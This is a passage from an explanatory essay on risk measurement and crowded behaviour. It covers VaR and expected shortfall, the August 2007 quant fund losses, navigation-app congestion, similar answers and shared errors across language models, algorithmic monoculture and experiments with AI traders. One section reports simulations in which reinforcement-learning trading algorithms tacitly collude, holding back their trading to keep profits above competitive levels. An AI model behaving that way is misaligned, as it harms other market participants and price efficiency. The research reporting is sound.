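After the crisis, regulators moved towards expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. It corrects a defect in VaR, which Danielsson illustrates with an example he credits to Marco Avellaneda. Suppose 100 companies each issue bonds at 100 dollars, and each company has an independent 1 percent chance of defaulting. If a company defaults, the owner of its bond loses the 100 dollars. Otherwise the bond earns 2 dollars. One investor puts 10,000 dollars into a single company's bonds, and another buys one bond from each company.

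| | All in one company | Spread over 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at the 95 percent level | $0 | $106 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 percent of cases | $1,840 | about $150 |

The first investor has only a 1 percent chance of any loss, so her VaR at the 95 percent level is zero, even though she could lose everything. The second investor will probably have a few defaults at worst, but VaR makes her look riskier. Expected shortfall ranks them correctly because it includes the size of the rare loss.

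Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR because researchers have to estimate the average of a few very bad days. O'Brien and Szerszen found that their estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably good before the crisis but too low during it. VoxEU's *Why risk is hard to measure* concludes that VaR is better in practice, though forecasters can manipulate it more easily.

Replacing VaR with expected shortfall does little to reduce forced selling. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, VaR at the 99 percent level is 2.33 standard deviations, and expected shortfall for the worst 2.5 percent of days is 2.34. When volatility rises by a quarter, both rise by a quarter, and the bank in the example has to shrink from 200 million dollars to 160 million under either measure.

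The choice of data used to calculate VaR matters more. In 2009 regulators adopted interim rules, known as Basel II.5, that added a second VaR calculated from a period of severe market stress. IFLR's *PRIMER* says that VaR had by then proved inadequate in times of high stress, partly because it assumed that a bank could always sell its positions within a set period. If the stressed VaR is 10 percent of assets and a bank needs equity equal to the sum of the two VaRs, a rise in current VaR from 5 to 6.25 percent raises the total from 15 to 16.25 percent. The bank then has to shrink by about 8 percent, instead of the 20 percent required if only current VaR counted.

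The Basel Committee's later standard, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, replaces VaR in the main capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. Countries have introduced the standard at different times, and the European Union postponed its start to 2027. Expected shortfall is based on a stressed period that stays the same when markets become turbulent, so the capital requirement should rise much less in a crisis. But traders' internal limits and lenders' demands may still follow current volatility, and losses will still reduce a bank's equity.

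Danielsson's column recommended simpler rules, such as a fixed limit on leverage. It quoted Philipp Hildebrand of the Swiss National Bank, who observed that the two largest Swiss banks had been among the best-capitalised large banks in the world by risk-based measures and among the worst by leverage. With a fixed leverage limit of 20, the bank in the example would not have had to sell when its measured risk rose. But if prices then fell by 1 percent for some other reason, it would still have had to sell 38 million dollars of assets, and every other bank at the limit would have had to sell too.

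## Crowded trading strategies and the losses of August 2007

Quant funds, which are hedge funds that trade by statistical model, can face the same trouble as banks near their VaR limits. If many of them use similar models, they hold similar shares, and each fund's sales cause losses for the others. Traders call this crowding. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quant funds in America lost more in four days than had seemed possible under their models.

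### How a long-short fund makes and loses money

A long-short equity fund buys shares it expects to do well and shorts shares it expects to do badly. To short shares, it borrows and sells them, then later buys them back to return them, so it gains if their price falls. A fund with 10 million dollars might buy shares worth 10 million and short others worth 10 million. If every share falls by 5 percent, it loses 500,000 dollars on the first group and gains 500,000 on the second. If the first group rises by 2 percent and the second by only 1 percent, it makes 100,000 dollars.

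This profit slowly shrinks as more funds pursue it. A share might cost 100 dollars today and reach 104 dollars in a month, once investors have understood some news. A fund that alone foresees the rise earns 4 dollars a share. If so many funds use the same method that their buying immediately lifts the price to 103 dollars, each earns 1 dollar a share. A fund can make up for this by borrowing to hold four times as many shares.

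A strategy's popularity can also cause a sudden loss. Suppose some of the funds need cash and sell, and the price drops from 103 to 97 dollars, although nothing has changed at the company. A fund that hasn't borrowed loses about 6 percent. One that has borrowed to hold four times as many shares loses about 23 percent, and may have to sell as well. Funds closing their short positions have to buy back the shares they shorted, which pushes the prices of those shares up. A fund built to be unaffected by the market as a whole can therefore lose on both its long and short positions at once.

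### Reconstructing the week

According to press reports at the time, one fund run by Highbridge Capital Management had lost 18 percent for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent of its value in a week. Funds keep their positions secret, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) uses actual share prices to calculate what typical strategies would have earned.

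They began by simulating five long-short portfolios, each based on a well-known measure. Three of the measures compare a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its share price, and the other two track recent growth in the share price and in earnings. Each month they ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index by each measure, and the matching portfolio bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth. If real funds were closing positions like these, trading should have been unusually heavy at both ends of the rankings. In early August the rankings accounted for more than 10 percent of the differences in trading between companies, a share that had stayed below 5 percent until July.

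They also simulated a market maker, a trader who buys from people in a hurry to sell and sells to people in a hurry to buy. Market makers profit when prices then settle back. The simulated trader bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better. A faster version did the same every five minutes. Both normally made money but lost it when prices kept moving in one direction. This happens when somebody spends hours or days selling a large portfolio, so the losses are a sign of sustained selling.

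The table shows what each version earned on each day of the week.

| August 2007 | Daily version | Five-minute version, average per position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | −0.30% | −0.013% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.47% | −0.011% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.88% | −0.187% |
| Thursday 9 | −3.99% | −0.098% |
| Friday 10 | +6.85% | −0.044% |

From January to July, the daily version's results had a standard deviation of 0.36 percent, so Thursday's loss was about 11 times that. By Thursday evening the strategy had lost more than 8 percent, and on Friday it regained about three-quarters of that loss. The five long-short portfolios also recovered nearly all their losses from the previous four days. The five-minute version still lost money on Friday, probably because the recovery was itself a steady movement in one direction.

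The rebound is the best evidence that selling pressure, not bad news about the companies, caused the losses.

Many funds could not benefit fully from the rebound because they had borrowed. Khandani and Lo simulated a portfolio with one dollar of shares long and one dollar short for each dollar of capital, which they count as leverage of 2:1. Real funds of this kind commonly used 4:1 to 10:1. At 8:1, a fund that began the week with $100 million and followed the daily version would have had about $69 million on Thursday evening. If it kept the same leverage, Friday's gain would have brought it back to $88 million. If it had cut leverage to 2:1 after Thursday's loss, it would have ended the week with $74 million.

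### Two waves of selling and an unknown first seller

Khandani and Lo used prices at five-minute intervals to estimate when the selling began. They identified a first wave from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August. The portfolios based on book value and earnings relative to price fell abruptly, while the other three rose a little. Somebody was probably selling shares that looked cheap by those two measures. Trading then returned to normal.

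The second wave began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 13:00. That day, the five-minute strategy lost money on the full set of shares for the first time since the transaction data began in July. It did worst among companies ranked highest or lowest for earnings growth and book value, especially financial companies.

The heaviest losses came on Wednesday and Thursday, but the rankings explained trading volume about as well then as they had earlier in the week. Khandani and Lo therefore doubted that more selling by long-short funds was the whole explanation. They suspected that hedge funds acting as market makers had lost money on Monday and Tuesday and stopped trading. Unlike the stock exchange's official market makers, these funds had no duty to continue. Anyone who took the simulated market maker's positions at Wednesday's close and held them for five trading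 days would have earned 8.2 percent, which suggests that few traders were willing to do so. Khandani and Lo's explanation is an inference, partly by elimination, because they had no records of who traded.

They also do not know who sold first, or why. The simulated returns fit two possible explanations. A large firm with several strategies may have lost money on subprime mortgages and sold shares to raise cash because shares were easier to sell. Or several quant managers, worried by the trouble in credit markets, may each have decided to reduce their borrowing without realising how many others held the same shares. In the second case, the selling could have started without anyone being forced to sell.

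Khandani and Lo wrote in 2007 that some professionals directly involved knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even those people might not have understood what was going on around them.

If the trigger was the mortgage market, the quant funds' models did not cause the first sale. But their use probably explains how the losses spread, because a sale by one fund would have done much less damage if other funds had not used similar models to choose their shares.

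### Why a fund's own records did not reveal the danger

Suppose a fund owns 1 million shares of a company, and 2 million of the company's shares trade each day. If the fund limits its sales to a tenth of daily trading, it can sell everything in five days. But if 20 funds each own 1 million shares, their combined holdings equal ten days of all trading in the stock, so they cannot all sell in five. Each fund's own records look the same in both cases until the other funds start to sell.

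Past returns may make a crowded strategy look safer. As new funds buy shares that earlier funds already hold, they raise the prices, and the earlier funds record steady gains. These gains lower measured risk and so encourage borrowing, as calm markets do at banks with VaR limits. Khandani and Lo report that the funds with the highest leverage used rapid trading strategies, whose returns had varied least.

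They quote Rothman, an investment-bank analyst, who wrote that the risk models had failed because nobody had calibrated them for "quant managers/models becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion". As with VaR, a longer record would not have helped if it came from years when few funds used the strategy.

Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, explains why a trader who knows a trade might be crowded may still be unable to adjust for it. With many strategies, which he calls unanchored, she cannot tell how many others are entering the same trade.

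An anchored strategy is easier to judge. If two classes of a company's shares pay the same dividends but one costs 95 dollars and the other 100, traders can buy the cheaper class and short the more expensive one. Once enough traders do this, the gap closes, and latecomers can see that no profit is left.

Suppose a trader buys shares that have recently risen. A share has gone from 100 to 105 dollars after good news, and in her records such shares usually turn out to be worth 110. Each trader who follows this strategy buys enough to raise the price by 5 cents. With 100 traders, the price reaches 110. With 50, it stops at 107.50, and they should all have bought more. With 200, it reaches 115, and they lose money when it falls back. To decide how much to buy, she has to know how many others are buying, and she can't work that out from the price of 105. Even if she knew the usual number, she would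 buy too much on some occasions and too little on others. Adding traders with good information can therefore push prices further from their proper value.

Borrowing adds a second problem in Stein's account. A trader who borrows the amount that is best for her considers what a forced sale would cost her, but not what it would cost everyone else who holds the same shares. If all traders do this, they borrow more than is best for them as a group, and a severe crash becomes more likely. Stein thinks limits on borrowing could help in some cases.

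### Quant fund losses in 2025 and 2026

Quant funds have had several bad periods since the summer of 2025, all much milder than August 2007. From the start of June to late July 2025, long-short quant funds lost 4.2 percent by Goldman Sachs's estimate, while American shares rose by about 8 percent. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) traces the losses to prices moving slowly and steadily against the funds' usual positions. Shares that many investors had shorted rose, while shares of profitable companies and recent winners lagged. Several of these moves were about twice as large as MSCI's risk model had forecast, or more.

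Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) cites Goldman's view that funds lost money while trying to leave crowded trades, especially short positions. But Reuters also describes individual investors betting on riskier parts of the market. These investors could have started the rise in heavily shorted shares, and the funds could then have added to it by buying shares to close their short positions.

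MSCI looked for signs of crowding in how shares moved together. Shares held by the same funds tend to rise and fall together, and this tendency weakened during June and July for four of the measures MSCI examined. It concluded that funds had probably reduced some crowded positions, though it had no access to their holdings and it sells tools for measuring crowding. The recovery was also slower than in 2007. In the last week of July, funds regained about 30 percent of that month's losses, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025).

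More losses followed in October, when shares and other assets that had been rising suddenly fell. Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds* put the average loss at 1.7 percent for the month so far, but a 20-billion-dollar fund run by Renaissance Technologies reportedly lost about 15 percent by 10 October. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026) reported estimates of the losses in early January 2026, which ranged from about 1 percent, from Goldman, to 2.8 percent for funds focused on American shares, from UBS.

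Quant funds' gains for 2026 fell from 14.4 percent on 22 June to 10.8 percent in early July, a loss of about 3 percent of their value. Mackenzie and Cooper report in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that Goldman again blamed crowded trades. But stock-picking funds lost 2.2 percent over the same period, and chipmakers' shares were swinging widely, so the trouble was not confined to funds that trade by model.

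It isn't even clear which positions lost money. Mackenzie and Cooper describe losses on bets against crowded markets, while Hedgeweek's *AI-led market reversal hits quant hedge funds as crowded trades unravel* reports losses on shares that many funds owned. Banks such as Goldman handle trades for many hedge funds and can see their clients' positions, so they can recognise crowding more easily than Khandani and Lo could. But they publish mostly averages, and outsiders cannot check their explanations.

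### What happens to a strategy after publication

To measure how a strategy's returns slowly erode, researchers need to know when other traders learned of it, and academic publication provides a date. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 measures that published studies had found to predict which shares would outperform others.

A strategy may do worse after publication because it was never as good as it looked. Researchers try many measures, and journals publish those that worked, some partly by luck. McLean and Pontiff separated the effect of luck from the effect of trading on the finding by using the period between the end of a study's data and its publication. During that period, the effect of luck should already be gone, but most traders have not yet heard of the finding.

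Returns were on average 26 percent lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58 percent lower after publication. A strategy that earned 1 percent a month in the original study would have earned 0.74 percent before publication and 0.42 percent afterwards. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percent of the original return to investors who traded on the published finding. They treat 26 percent as the most that luck could explain, since some of that earlier fall may have come from investors who saw the finding before it was published.

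Other results support their explanation. Returns were higher in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where it costs more to exploit a finding. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* also reports that, once a strategy is published, its returns move more closely with those of other published strategies, as one would expect if the same funds trade many of them. A fund that spreads its money over several published strategies may therefore be less protected than it would expect from its older data.

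The division between luck and trading is less certain. In a May 2013 draft based on 82 measures, McLean and Pontiff put the decline in returns at about 10 percent before publication and 35 percent after it, which left 25 percentage points for trading. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann later estimated that selective publication had inflated average returns by only about 12 percent, which would attribute more of the decline to trading. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 strategies in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Their result counts against luck as the main cause, because returns due to luck should disappear in every country. But it also shows that publication does not erode profits unless enough traders act on it, and the American figure may not apply elsewhere.

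### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

Researchers can test whether a newer strategy, trading on a language model's reading of the news, is eroding in the same way. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. When the insurer Cigna dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, a commercial scoring tool rated the news as good for Humana. GPT-4 answered that it was bad, because Humana's shareholders might lose the extra money a buyer would have paid.

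Most of the price movement happened before anyone could trade on the headline, but prices also tended to drift further in the direction GPT-4 had indicated. A strategy that bought stocks at the market's opening after good overnight headlines, shorted them after bad ones, and exited at the close earned an average of 0.34 percent a day before trading costs.

Lopez-Lira and Tang measured the strategy's performance by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, scaled to a year. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. They attribute the decline to more investors using language models. If many traders read a headline the way GPT-4 does, the price adjusts at once, leaving little drift to exploit.

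They call this evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than the steady decline makes it look. More than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until November 2022. Some asset managers were already using generative AI that year, but probably too few to explain such a large early drop.

The figures are also noisy. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is about 1 for a year, 1.5 for five months and 2 for a quarter. The fall from the first period to the last is about two standard errors, which is borderline. The fall from 2022 to 2024, when use of ChatGPT grew most, is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

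A stronger test would compare the decline in profits across kinds of news. GPT-4 did much better than the older GPT-3.5 on reports of company insiders buying or selling shares, but hardly any better on dividend announcements. If the spread of better models caused the decline, profits should have fallen more on insider reports than on dividend announcements.

Lopez-Lira told i3 Invest (*Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*) that the simplest version of the ChatGPT strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets. Even in the American data, prices of large companies no longer drifted after bad news, while those of small companies still did.

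Anyone who relies on share prices benefits when prices adjust faster to news, even if that ruins the strategy. But smaller profits would not make the strategy safer for funds that borrowed more to make up for them.

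## Many people following the same AI advice

The trader in Stein's account can't tell how many others are buying the same share. A driver who asks an app for the fastest route has the same problem, but the company that runs the app may know how many people it is sending the same way. Whether it can use that knowledge to prevent a traffic jam depends partly on how many drivers use other apps.

### A fast road and a slow road

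Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town every morning. Road A takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n cars use it, and road B always takes 25 minutes. With 200 cars on A, the trip takes 14 minutes, so an AI advisor is right to tell a driver to take A. This remains good advice for each additional driver until A has 750 cars, when both roads take 25 minutes. But if all 1,000 drivers act on the 14-minute figure, A takes 30 minutes. If they all switch to B the next day, A would take 10 minutes, and an advisor relying on that figure would send everyone back to A the day after.

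Better data would stop these swings. Advisors with an exact count of the cars on road A could recommend it to 750 drivers and then stop. But everyone would take 25 minutes, which is no faster than if road A did not exist.

A single advisor serving everyone could do better by sending only 375 drivers to A. They would take 17.5 minutes, the other 625 would take 25, and the average would be 22.2 minutes, the lowest of any split. Sending one more driver to A would save that driver 7.5 minutes but delay the 375 already there by a fiftieth of a minute each, or 7.5 minutes in total. If the advisor rotated the drivers evenly, each would get road A on three days out of eight.

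Separate advisors could not keep traffic at that level. Any driver on B could save 7.5 minutes by taking A, so an advisor that serves only that driver should recommend A.

Even a large service would struggle to coordinate its users on its own. Suppose half the drivers use an app that minimises its users' average travel time, and the other half use apps that give each driver the fastest route. The 500 drivers with the other apps all take A. The coordinating app gets the lowest average for its users by sending 125 of them there too, so A takes 22.5 minutes. This shortens the average trip for both groups, but the coordinating app's users average 24.4 minutes, so they have a reason to switch to the other apps, whose users take 22.5.

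### When better-informed drivers end up slower

In the road example, drivers who learn about A are no worse off once traffic has settled, because they can always go back to B. Only the 200 who already used A lose, since their trip now takes 25 minutes instead of 14. On more complicated road networks, even the drivers who receive the information can lose.

Suppose 1,000 drivers can go from home to work through either North Bridge or South Bridge. The road from home to North Bridge takes n/50 minutes, where n is the number of drivers on it, and the road from there to work takes 25. The road from home to South Bridge takes 25 minutes, and the road from there to work takes n/50. The drivers split evenly, and everyone takes 35 minutes (10 + 25).

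Now an app shows everyone a one-minute shortcut from North Bridge to South Bridge. The first driver to use it takes only 21 minutes (10 + 1 + 10). But when all 1,000 use it, the trip takes 41 minutes (20 + 1 + 20). Nobody gains by going back to an old route, because that would take 45 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, named after Dietrich Braess, who described in 1968 how an extra road can slow traffic.

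In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) extended the paradox to drivers who know different roads. In one of their examples, one group of drivers learns of a road and moves onto it. The extra traffic pushes a second group onto another road that the first group also uses, and travel time rises by a tenth for both groups.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that only certain simple networks, such as parallel roads or several sets of parallel roads one after another, guarantee that better-informed drivers will not end up worse off. Few real networks are that simple. On any other network, some pattern of delays would produce the paradox, though the proof does not show how often such patterns occur. They also found that the worst possible outcome is no worse when drivers have different information than when all drivers know every road.

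### What navigation apps do to traffic

Navigation apps already advise enough drivers for these effects to matter. According to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), Google Maps had more than 2 billion monthly users worldwide, and Gaode Map had 730 million in China in 2022. Apps have diverted cars from congested highways onto residential streets not designed for heavy traffic, including in the Sherman Oaks district of Los Angeles and Fremont, California.

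Most of the evidence on whole cities comes from simulations. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from GPS records and collected routes from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who followed a service from zero to 100 percent in ten-point steps. The remaining drivers took roughly the fastest route, with small random mistakes.

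When all drivers followed the advice in heavy traffic, they used 12 to 14 percent fewer road segments in Florence than when none did, 4 to 7 percent fewer in Milan and 10 to 14 percent fewer in Rome. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied more. In Rome, Google Maps cut emissions most when 40 percent of drivers used it, but when all drivers used it, emissions were 2.2 percent higher than with no navigation service. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent at full adoption, partly because they moved drivers onto large, lightly used roads.

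A navigation service designed to save fuel followed much the same pattern as the others, so better advice for each driver did not solve the problem. A mixture of services did not solve it either, probably because their routes overlapped by 76 percent on average.

Cornacchia and colleagues used routes based on typical traffic, so the simulated services could not steer drivers away from jams that their own advice had caused. Services with live data might spread traffic better. Arora and other Google researchers (2021) used current traffic in a simulation of Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps saved its users 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their emissions. Traffic was light at the time because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so there was less congestion for the app to worsen.

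Google has since tested coordinated advice on real roads in a six-month experiment in ten large American cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). Google chose about 100 frequently congested road segments in each city and, on alternating days, set Google Maps to prefer other routes with similar travel times. Fewer than 2 percent of trips received a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the chosen segments and by about 0.35 percent across all the roads affected, including those that received the extra cars.

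The road example shows why so few trips can matter. When 750 cars are on A and both roads take 25 minutes, moving 20 drivers to B doesn't lengthen their trips, and it shortens the trip on A to 24.6 minutes for the other 730. Google's experiment compared the change with its ordinary advice, so choosing the best route for each driver separately had left some time to be saved. The figures come from Google's own engineers, but switching the change on and off on alternate days is a much stronger design than a simulation.

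### How similar are language models' answers?

Language models advise people on many choices besides which route to take. A user who wants a different answer can ask a different model, but this helps only if the models give different answers.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They collected 50 answers from each model to each request. To measure how similar two answers were, they used software that represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers and compares the lists. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while answers to the same request from two different models typically averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto, word for word.

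These scores overstate how much the models agree, because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request did not explain all of the similarity.

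The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent used a river while 13.6 percent used a weaver. Some answers contained several metaphors, and the other comparisons varied widely. Schaeffer and colleagues call the description of two clusters wrong. They also found that time was one of the least varied of 12 topics and that changing the prompt made the answers more diverse.

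If the question is how many people receive the same advice, though, one dominant answer is worse than two equally common ones. The quiet beach from the earlier example has room for 150 more visitors. Suppose 1,000 people ask various AI advisors for a quiet beach and half act on the answer. If 80 percent of the answers name this beach, 400 people will come, compared with 50 if only 10 percent do. Recommending the same metaphor to many people does much less harm, because any number of people can use it at once.

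Neither study compared the models with people, who also repeat each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett made this comparison on creative tasks and found that language models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

In their own study, Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake, which is a more serious problem for an advisor. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another.

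| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Checking one good model's answer against another may therefore give less protection than people expect.

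Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. Even so, at an agreement rate of 60 percent, a second model will often give the same wrong answer as the first.

The number of people exposed to such errors has grown quickly. In the speech *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Jefferson reports that 55 percent of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from 45 percent a year earlier. The share who used it for work rose from 33 to 37 percent. These figures cover all generative AI, so they do not show how many people relied on any one model or acted on its recommendations.

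### A more accurate model that makes its users worse off

Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can be worse off as a group when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

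A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one engineer, and one of the many applicants is outstanding. A firm that does its own interviews identifies her half the time, and the two firms' mistakes are independent. A screening program identifies her 70 percent of the time. When it misses her, it ranks her so low that no firm using it will hire her. The firms choose in random order. The table gives the probability that each firm hires her.

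| How the firms choose | First company | Second company | Either company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both interview | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| First uses the program, second interviews | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the program | 35% | 35% | 70% |

The first company does better with the program whether the second interviews (52.5 percent instead of 37.5) or uses the program too (35 percent instead of 32.5). Each company therefore has a reason to adopt the program whatever the other does. But when both use it, the outstanding engineer is less likely to get either job than when both used a less accurate method, because the second company no longer corrects the first one's mistakes.

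The loss in this example is small, at five percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in several other models of monoculture.

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas with 60 real résumés, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models. They first assumed that every firm was filling the same kind of job and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview. If all the firms shared one model, the figure would be 75 percent, since they would all interview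 the same people. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

They then simulated a market in which each firm hired one person. When firms used language models, they hired the fewest of the best applicants if they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest. Firms did best when each used one of five recent models from five different AI companies. Those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but the five were accurate enough to make up for it.

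Applicants who found work were better off when all firms used the same model, because the firms wanted the same people, who received several offers and could take the job they liked most. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked people at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. The effect on applicants therefore depends on whether one measures how many people get no interviews or how much those who are hired like their jobs.

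### Experiments with AI traders

In financial markets, regulators worry that AI advisors will make investors herd, or copy each other instead of using what they know themselves. Herding can be sensible for an individual. Suppose each investor has a private tip about whether a share is good or bad, and each tip is right 70 percent of the time. The first two investors buy, so a third can infer that both had good tips. If her own tip is bad and the price has not moved, the share still has a 70 percent chance of being good, because the two good tips outweigh her bad one. She should therefore buy whatever her tip is, which means later investors can't learn her tip from her purchase, and a long run of buyers can rest on only two tips.

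In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed market trends less than people do. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI investment advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. The models did herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, although herding was then the best choice. In a conference discussion of the paper, Liu noted that the direction of the effect is unclear in theory, because a computer program might have fewer human biases or might reflect them.

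This result is reassuring about copying, but investors can also act alike without copying. In a herding experiment, researchers give each participant separate private information, but investors who all ask one language model about the same public headline may get the same interpretation and trade the same way without watching each other. Researchers could test for that risk by giving many copies of a model, or several different models, the same news and measuring how often they recommend the same trade.

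In another set of experiments, trading algorithms bought too little instead of crowding into the same trade. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated several traders with good information about an asset's value. Each used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading model in which large orders move the price.

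Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price reaches $108, and each makes $16,000. If each bought only 3,000 shares, the price would stop at $106 and each would make $18,000. But a trader who expects the other to buy 3,000 can make $20,250 by buying 4,500, so restraint normally breaks down.

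In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, it often did not break down. The algorithms kept earning more than competition would allow, without communicating or having any agreement. An earlier version of the work (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) identifies two causes. The first is a threat of punishment. If one algorithm buys heavily, the others trade more aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits. The second is biased learning. An algorithm that loses money on a large order through bad luck may avoid large orders afterwards, and if the others learn the same way, they all stay cautious.

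Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the paper itself says there was none. This is a fair complaint about the word, and it matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it does not affect the finding about prices. In the example, the share still stops at 106 dollars instead of 108, further from its true value of 112. A more important limitation is that the traders were simple learning programs in an artificial market, so the results may not apply to language models or to markets with many different kinds of trader.

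### What financial authorities have warned about

In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed risks including reliance on a few suppliers and the chance that firms using similar models would trade alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that such firms could take similar positions and make a crisis worse by reacting in the same way. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund said it expected AI to improve risk management and make trading easier, but also to make markets move faster and perhaps become more volatile under stress.

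In a 2023 blog post quoted in Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023), Bank of England staff warned that if several firms traded with models whose workings they could not inspect, neither the firms nor their supervisors could easily predict the effect on markets. In a November 2025 speech, a Federal Reserve official said generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

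These are warnings about what might happen, and the experiments with AI traders took place in laboratories and simulations. The closest observed case is August 2007, but the quant funds had built their own models and were not following a shared AI advisor. There is better evidence from real use of navigation apps, which have sent traffic onto unsuitable streets. Google has also measured the benefit of sending some traffic elsewhere.

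Financial supervisors could gather similar evidence when a supplier updates a widely used model. If firms that use it start trading more alike just after the update, while firms that use other models do not, the shared model is a more likely cause than news that reached everyone.

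## People and institutions that adapt to AI advisors

An AI advisor can also change the behaviour it learned from even when its users act at different times. Doctors who use a risk score treat one patient at a time, but after a year the hospital's records describe patients whose care depended on the score. Job applicants, website owners and colleagues may also adjust to an advisor over months. These cases resemble Lucas's because the relationships in the old data depended on how people behaved before anyone used the advisor.

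### A warning sign that comes to look harmless

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of patients with a certain pattern of blood test results develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, unless doctors treat them early. Early treatment prevents two-thirds of these cases. A hospital introduces a score that raises an alarm when the predicted risk is above 15 percent. Doctors give early treatment to every patient who triggers the alarm, and only 10 percent of those with the pattern develop sepsis.

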